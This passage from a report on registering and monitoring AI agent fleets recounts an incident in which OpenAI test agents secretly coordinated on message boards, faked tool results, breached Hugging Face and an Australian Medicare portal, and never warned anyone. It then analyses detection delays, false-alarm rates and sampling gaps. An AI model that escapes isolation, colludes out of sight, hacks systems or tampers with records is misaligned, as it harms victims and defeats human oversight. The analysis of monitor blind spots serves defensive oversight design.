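Agents that are supposed to be isolated have no permitted contacts, so a single message between two of them is enough to raise an alarm, even if nobody understands it. Within three hours of the first post on the main July board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Counting the agents that were leaving text in the package service could have exposed the board well before the attack began.

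Watching the shared service would also have been more reliable than reading a few agents' logs. OpenAI hasn't published the exact number of agents it launched. If it was 40,000, only 3% used the board, and a reviewer who read 20 runs at random would have had a 54% chance (0.97^20) of finding none that used it.

But one OpenAI team had already seen an agent use the first message board in late May, and the responders to the June alert had seen it too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. The attack began 14 days after the June alert. A better detector wouldn't have helped much if the people who received its alerts had again let the test continue. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't grasped the significance of the board.

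OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity after a serious alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company claims that its current monitoring, which reads agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. METR didn't check this claim. It is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about their plans, but OpenAI made it after studying the incident in detail. Catching the next group of agents, which may behave differently, is a harder test of the monitoring.

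At Marlow, an alarm for every message would be useless because the agents have to talk to each other. OpenAI likewise trains its models to cooperate through an approved tool. So the monitoring software has to look for contacts that don't belong to any recorded task, or for many agents suddenly changing their behaviour together.

The number of possible contacts grows quickly. Each of *n* agents can pair with *n* − 1 others, which counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is:

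*n*(*n* − 1)/2

Ten agents can form 45 pairs, and 1,200 agents can form 719,400. Comparing every pair for suspicious similarities would produce too many false alarms. Even a test that flagged only one innocent pair in a thousand would raise about 719 false alarms among 1,200 innocent agents.

Storage is a much smaller problem, because Marlow needs to store only the contacts it has observed. In an order involving the purchasing agent, eight helpers and Tessel's agent, the helpers talk only to the purchasing agent, so nine of the 45 possible pairs are in contact. METR counted 24,778 messages addressed to a particular agent. Even if each had connected a different pair, they would cover only 3.4% of the 719,400 possible pairs. For each contact, Marlow could store the two agents, the task, the channel, the first and last times, and the number of messages. A post on an open board is best stored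 as a link between its author and the board, with another link for each agent that reads it, because linking every possible pair separately would again require hundreds of thousands of links.

Two agents may have been in contact even if such a record shows no link between them. OpenAI estimates that the main July board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication that passed through the package service, and METR found signs of a smaller amount elsewhere. Closing a channel may not help for long. OpenAI erased the earlier board on 6 July, and agents had started new ones within two days.

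Agents may also tamper with the evidence. METR found faked tool results in at least 96 of the runs it examined, all apparently small experiments. According to OpenAI's report, none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its scoring programs and monitors use. The two accounts may refer to different records, but companies shouldn't rely on logs that an agent can reach. The package service's own logs wouldn't have been safe either, because agents gained control of that service too. Companies should copy log entries to a separate system as soon as the events happen.

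A company also can't expect agents to report each other. METR searched the runs for attempts to warn a person about the cheating or the attack. It found three to six runs in which an agent briefly considered warning someone, and none in which an agent did.

### How long detection and disclosure took

On 18 June, a few weeks before the Hugging Face attack, another OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines when it broke into the system behind an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. OpenAI took much longer to notice this break-in than the Hugging Face attack. It found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

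According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026), OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August. It informed the government agency that runs the portal on 10 September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September. The next table gives the delays in both cases, counted from the first day of unauthorised access.

| Days until | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
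|---|---|---|
| The affected organisation detected it unaided | 2 or fewer | It didn't |
| OpenAI linked it to its own agent or agents | 9 | 54 |
| OpenAI informed the affected organisation | 9 | 84 |
| The public learned of the breach | 5 | 98 |
| The public learned that OpenAI was responsible | 10 | 98 |

The date of public disclosure is a poor substitute for the date of detection. Using it would make OpenAI's detection look four days faster than it was in the Hugging Face case, because the victim disclosed the incident before OpenAI knew its agents were involved, and 44 days slower in the Medicare case. A company could also improve its disclosure times by publishing sooner, without getting better at detection.

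Hugging Face had cut off the intruders by 13 July but didn't know who they were. OpenAI had records of its agents' actions but didn't realise that they had attacked anyone. The companies connected the attack to OpenAI's agents when OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and had found the address of OpenAI's package service during its investigation.

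The Australian government's systems failed to detect the Medicare breach, and Albanese said an investigation would look at why, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports. OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed old activity. An OpenAI spokesperson told Information Age, in *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, that the company had begun this review after the Hugging Face attack. Without that attack, the breach might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Average detection times are too optimistic because they leave out incidents that nobody has found yet.

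OpenAI took another 30 days after its discovery to email the agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes documents, later tabled in parliament, which show that the email went to an address for security tip-offs from the public. Staff saw it almost 36 hours later during a daily check of the inbox, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard about it. Even then, the government had to rely on OpenAI to explain what had happened. According to WBOI's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026), officials weren't confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing two days before the public announcement.

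Marlow and Tessel could avoid some of these delays by agreeing in advance on whom to phone, how soon to call after finding a problem, and which task references and logs to hand over.

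## Dividing effort between registry and monitoring as the network grows

With 60 registry entries, Marlow can recheck every agent each month and have a buyer look into every alert. A company with 10,000 agents can't give all of them that much attention, so it has to decide which to review carefully, which to watch constantly and which to check only now and then.

### How the work grows

Registry work grows with the number of agents that arrive, change or leave. Sweeps also take longer as entries accumulate, even if no entry changes. Monitoring work grows with the number of actions, so an agent that starts acting twice as fast takes about twice as much work to monitor. Human review grows with the number of alerts.

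Suppose that Harrow, a larger invented manufacturer, has 10,000 agents. Everything in the middle column of the next table is an assumption.

| Work | Assumption | Load per day |
|---|---|---|
| Registry updates | 50 new agents and 100 changed entries a day | 150 updates |
| Sweep | One check of every entry every 30 days | 333 checks |
| Monitoring | 10 tasks per agent a day, 20 actions per task | 2 million actions |
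| Review of alerts | 10 agents misbehave in a day; a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others | 109 alerts |

Computers can easily handle the registry updates. In *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a prototype registry that ran each of its components on one two-processor server. Registrations took 58 milliseconds on average, and lookups took 25. The prototype managed more than 19,000 registrations or 29,000 lookups a second, so it could register all of Harrow's agents in about half a second. If each of Harrow's two million daily actions began with a lookup, the registry would handle an average of only 23 lookups a second. Zhang and colleagues don't say how many agents the registry held during the test, though, and larger indexes usually take longer to search.

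New entries also have to reach every server that answers lookups. *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* (2026) describes a test of another design in which about 5,000 entries took 21 to 24 seconds to reach all the servers. That delay is short enough for a new purchasing agent but long for a helper agent that runs for ninety seconds.

These tests are tiny compared with the predicted numbers of agents. Singh and colleagues write of billions of agents, and in one place trillions, but they argue from the registries' designs and measure nothing at that scale. The market research company IDC projected in May 2025 that 1.3 billion agents would be automating work by 2028. Microsoft, which sells software for managing agents, sponsored that projection and cites it in a presentation (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft's own network is a more solid example, and the company reports more than 100,000 agents there. A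 figure of over 500,000, from a Microsoft presentation in April (Microsoft, 2026), also counts ordinary apps.

The registry's main burden is the time people spend reviewing updates. If someone spent ten minutes on each of Harrow's 150 daily updates, the work would take 25 hours a day. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* describes a registry where a person must approve each agent before publication, with no fast track yet for low-risk changes. This was manageable in a trial with six agents. Harrow could have software approve most updates and send people only those that give an agent access to money or confidential data. If that were one update in ten, the reviews would take two and a half hours a day.

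Recording what the agents do also adds little overhead, though the records take up space. *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026) measured an average of 4.6 MB of records per request, and recording slowed requests by only 0.1%. If each of Harrow's 100,000 daily tasks produced that much, the records would fill 460 GB a day. *The Hidden Footprint* (2026) counts everything an agent leaves on disk, including working files and caches, and reports about 56 MB per round of work for a system that prepares price quotes. At that amount per task, Harrow would accumulate 5.6 TB a day. Much of this data is duplicated, and in the same study a program that removed repeated data reduced the space needed by a factor of 4.8 to 32.7 without making the runs harder to reconstruct.

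Having a small AI model judge all two million of Harrow's actions would cost $600 a day. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for catching agents that go beyond their instructions, puts the price at $0.0003 per action. Fixed rules judged 74.2% of the actions in its tests with high confidence. If Harrow sent only the others to the model, the cost would fall to about $155 a day.

Monitors that look for harmful sequences of actions cost more because they have to reread earlier actions. In a task of 20 actions, a monitor that rereads the whole history after each one reads 210 actions instead of 20 (1 + 2 + … + 20). Unless it can reuse its earlier reading, the $600 would become about $6,300. This is a good reason to reserve such monitors for agents that could do serious damage.

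### Why most alerts are false

At ten minutes each, the 109 alerts would take reviewers 18 hours a day. Most of that time would go on agents that had done nothing wrong:

true alerts = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alerts = 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9

The detector wrongly flags just 1% of normal agents, but normal agents outnumber misbehaving ones by 999 to one, so only 9% of the alerts are true. People who look only at the 1% tend to expect far fewer false alerts, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. In 2000, Stefan Axelsson applied the idea to the detection of computer intrusions. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argued that the field still lacked a clear idea of how low a false alarm rate has to be.

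The next table varies the number of misbehaving agents and the false alarm rate. The detector still catches 95%.

| Misbehaving agents | False alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share true | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 9.5 | 500 | 2% | 85 |
| 10 | 1% | 9.5 | 100 | 9% | 18 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.5 | 10 | 49% | 3.2 |
| 1 | 1% | 0.95 | 100 | 1% | 17 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.95 | 10 | 9% | 1.8 |
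| 100 | 1% | 95 | 99 | 49% | 32 |

Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% saves 15 hours of review a day, while cutting the number of misbehaving agents from ten to one saves just over an hour. A company whose agents behave well therefore still has to do nearly all of the review.

*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) reports this problem with a detector for malicious computer commands, which produced far more false alarms than the researchers had expected. They still preferred extra false alarms to missed attacks, as long as analysts were available to sort through them. But if Harrow has one reviewer and 18 hours of alerts, more than half of the alerts will go unread, including some of the true ones.

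The detector in this example is also better than many real ones. *PrefixGuard* (2026) targeted a 10% false alarm rate when warning that an agent's task was about to fail. Its clearest success was on a benchmark where it caught 84% of failures with 9% false alarms. It caught at most 25% and 31% on two others, and never raised an alert on a fourth. Even the successful result would give Harrow about 890 alerts a day, which would take 148 hours to review.

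Harrow could instead start from the staff it has. One reviewer can handle 48 alerts in eight hours. If nine or ten of them are true, about 38 can be false, so the detector can flag at most 0.4% of normal agents. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) argues that review capacity sets the false alarm rate in practice, and points out that some monitors can't meet the limit. For example, if a monitor gives its highest possible score to 1% of normal agents, any threshold that flags one of them flags them all, so the rate can't fall to 0.4% unless the monitor flags nothing.

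*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) notes that an overall limit on false alarms doesn't limit them within each group of agents. All 38 false alarms could come from the same 200 payment agents. Nearly one in five of those agents would then raise a false alarm each day, and their owners would probably stop taking the alerts seriously.

Harrow also has to check what a supplier means by a "1%" false alarm rate. In these calculations, it is the share of normal agents that the detector flags in a day. If it were the share of normal actions flagged, two million actions would produce about 20,000 false alarms. A normal agent that took 200 actions would have an 87% chance of triggering at least one false alarm, provided the errors were independent.

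In practice, errors tend to cluster. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a detector that looks inside an AI model for signs that it is about to leak information. At a nominal false alarm rate of 5% per call, the detector would have flagged about 69% of runs if its errors were independent, but it flagged 59%. A company that halted every flagged run would still have stopped most of its work.

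Nobody has settled how much of an agent's work a monitor should judge at once. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) describes a single call to the AI model as too small a unit and a full run as expensive. In its example, an agent reads an outdated note from memory at step 3, and the note causes a failure at step 18.

A second AI model could read the alerts before people do. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that AI overseers missed only 1.4% of flawed work but rejected 39% of correct work. With the same error rates, a second model would still cut Harrow's 109 alerts to about 48, and the time people spend reviewing them from 18 hours to eight. That estimate is optimistic, because the second model will often flag the same harmless agents as the first detector.

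When the overseers also got a detailed record of how the work was done, they caught all the flawed work but rejected 60% of the correct work. With equal amounts of correct and flawed work, the record is worth including only if a miss is at least about fifteen times as bad as a false alarm. Most of Harrow's alerts are false, so there a miss would have to be about 160 times as bad, equivalent to losing 26 hours of a reviewer's time. The record might be justified for agents that can make large payments, but not for one that books meeting rooms.

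### Watching only some agents

Harrow could watch only the 500 agents with the widest permissions. Whether this makes the alerts more accurate depends on where the misbehaviour is.

| Agents watched | Misbehaving agents among them | True alerts | False alerts | Share true | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 10 | 9.5 | 99.9 | 9% | 18 |
| 500, if misbehaviour is spread evenly | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 9% | 0.9 |
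| 500, if half of it is among them | 5 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 49% | 1.6 |

If Harrow spreads its monitoring evenly, it gets a twentieth as many alerts, but the share that are true stays at 9%. It also stops watching 95% of the misbehaving agents.

This can still be the right choice if the 500 agents can do far more harm than the rest. Suppose a misbehaving agent causes €50,000 of damage on average if it is one of the 500 and €100 if it is not. The expected damage per day is then €25,000 from the 500 (0.5 × €50,000) and €950 from the others (9.5 × €100). Harrow would cover 96% of the expected damage by watching 5% of its agents.

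The calculation fails if Harrow picks the wrong 500. Harrow should rank agents by the permissions in their credentials, not by the limits in their registry entries. Agents with narrow permissions can also do serious harm together, as Marlow's four copies did with their bearing orders. The agents that attacked Hugging Face weren't supposed to reach the internet. Harrow should therefore keep fixed rules running on every agent, such as a spending total for each task, and have people read a sample of the otherwise unmonitored work.

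A random sample can miss a small group of bad agents. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) simulated a system in which one group, with 1% of the cases, failed 15% of the time and the rest failed 2% of the time. The system passed 85% of audits that sampled 400 random cases. It passed virtually every audit of 1,600 cases, because the larger sample measured the acceptable average more precisely. Auditors needed 312 cases from the small group to say anything reliable about it, and a random sample would have to include 31,200 cases to contain that many. Harrow should therefore sample separately within each type of agent.

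Microsoft already divides its effort by risk. According to its April presentation, it approves the lowest-risk agents automatically and publishes the next group while staff review them. Riskier agents wait for approval, and the riskiest need an exception. For the simplest agents, which have no files and take no actions, Microsoft doesn't require an owner and deletes those whose owner has left. Microsoft's *Governing AI agents at scale* (2026) likewise applies light governance to agents that only retrieve information, and stricter governance to those that carry out tasks.

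RCPmag's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion* (2026) reports that Microsoft has hundreds of thousands of agents, too many to review manually. Its administrators use software to prioritize them by permissions, usage and connectors (links to other services). This shows that a very large company finds the approach workable, but not that it picks out the right agents. Microsoft also sells the software, and in its April presentation it admitted to "partial blind spots" in monitoring.

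### Registry first or monitoring first

A company that can't build everything at once might start with the registry, because alerts are hard to act on without one. If a reviewer needs five extra minutes to find out who owns each agent, Harrow's 109 alerts take another nine hours a day. A registry also helps establish who is responsible for what an agent did, for instance if Tessel and Marlow end up in a contract dispute. It also gives reviewers a standard to compare behaviour against. Marlow's two orders of €4,900 are suspicious only because somebody recorded that orders above €5,000 need approval. Microsoft's registry combines these uses. According to Microsoft, it identifies agents whose owners have left, shows serious security alerts beside each agent, and lets administrators block an agent or give it a new owner.

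But the split order and the refund script are the best examples for starting with monitoring, because the registry alone would have caught neither. Monitoring also works better when things change quickly, as with short-lived helpers and model updates. Zhang and colleagues, who designed a registry, acknowledge that a correctly registered agent may still misuse its tools.

The Hugging Face attack is a harder case for both registries and monitoring. A complete registry wouldn't have revealed the message board, and staff let the tests continue despite the early alerts. Staff lacked a firm rule that contact between isolated agents must stop the test, and a person responsible for applying it. A registry can record the rule and the person responsible, but the company has to decide on them first.

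The case for starting with the registry is stronger when a company runs the agents itself, because the software is cheap and the company can make registration a condition of getting credentials. It should still switch on logging in its payment and login systems on the first day, because it can't create those records later. When strangers run the other agents in the network, monitoring has to come first, since nobody can force those agents to register honestly.

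### What to do in each kind of network

| | Small, stable company fleet | Many short-lived instances | Open network of strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register | Every agent, with its owner, tools and limits | The parent agent and each type of helper; software gives every instance an identifier | The agents you deal with, and who vouches for them |
| Probe | Every agent daily | The parent agent and the service that starts helpers | Each agent before the first deal and before large orders |
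| Watch constantly | Payments and other actions that are hard to undo | Credentials issued, number of instances, spending per task, contacts outside the task | Your own payments and the data you send |
| Sample | A few ordinary tasks a week | Complete runs from each type of helper | Finished work, especially from new partners |

Marlow's four purchasing agents belong in the first column and their helpers in the second. Marlow's dealings with Tessel belong in the third, although their contract means Marlow knows more about Tessel than it would about an anonymous agent on a blockchain.

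Short-lived instances rarely complete enough tasks to be judged individually, so Harrow should pool the results of identical ones. In another simulation from *Conformance as a Distribution*, a monitor checked for increases in a 2% failure rate. It always detected a jump to 20%, after 55 tasks on average. It detected a rise to 8% in only 45% of cases, after an average of 490 tasks. An agent doing ten tasks a day would take 49 days to complete that many, but a hundred identical copies would take half a day. However, pooling hides a fault that affects only one copy.

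AI models can also look for patterns across a collection of runs. *Insights Generator* (2026) compared five systems that do this and found average costs of $5 to $44 per analysis. Harrow could afford a weekly analysis for each of its main types of agent.

In an open network, even an agent's owner may know little about what it has done. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) examines Agentverse, a platform that hosts agents. Developers there could read recent log entries but couldn't search older ones, trace a task from step to step or get alerts about unusual behaviour. If a customer asked why an order failed last month, the developer might not be able to explain, so both the customer and the developer should keep their own records of the exchange.

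### An acceptance test

Harrow should test a tracking system on problems with known answers before relying on it. The pass marks below are examples, and Harrow should set its own before the test starts.

| Test | What Harrow does | Example pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Unregistered agents | Plants 20 harmless ones of at least five kinds | The system finds 18 within a week |
| Altered entries | Changes the limit, owner or endpoint in 20 entries | The system flags all 20 within a day |
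| Unused permissions | Gives 10 agents a permission they don't need | The system reports all 10 within 30 days |
| Timed withdrawal | Withdraws a test agent that has eight helpers and an order in a queue | No system accepts an action from any of them after 15 minutes |

The staff who run the tracking system shouldn't know what Harrow has planted, but one senior person should, so that nobody shuts down a factory over a test. The planted agents should include difficult ones, such as a script that uses an employee's login and a program that runs for a minute at night. Finding 18 of 20 is only rough evidence, since the true detection rate for such agents could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. Harrow should examine the two that the system missed, because real agents may be hidden in the same places.

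For the altered entries, Harrow should record who received each warning and whether the old spending limit stayed in force until someone approved the new one. Harrow should also change the tools of five more agents without editing their entries, because a system that only compares the text of entries will miss all five changes.

After the system has reported the unused permissions, one of the ten agents should use its extra permission once, on harmless test data. The system should raise an alert within minutes. Harrow should also include a permission that an agent needs only twice a year, to check that the system prompts the owner before removing it.

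Harrow should time the withdrawal from when someone reports that the test agent's key has leaked, so that the time includes finding the person who can make the decision. The agent and each of its helpers should then attempt an action on every system the agent can use, and the queued order should fail. Harrow should run the test on a busy day, since a withdrawal that takes seconds on an idle system may take much longer when entries are changing constantly and other computers rely on stored copies. Pautsch and colleagues planned their own test under those conditions.

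Throughout the test, Harrow should count the alerts about agents it hasn't tampered with and the hours people spend on them. A system that flagged all 10,000 agents every day would find every planted problem, but reviewing its alerts would take more than 1,600 hours a day.
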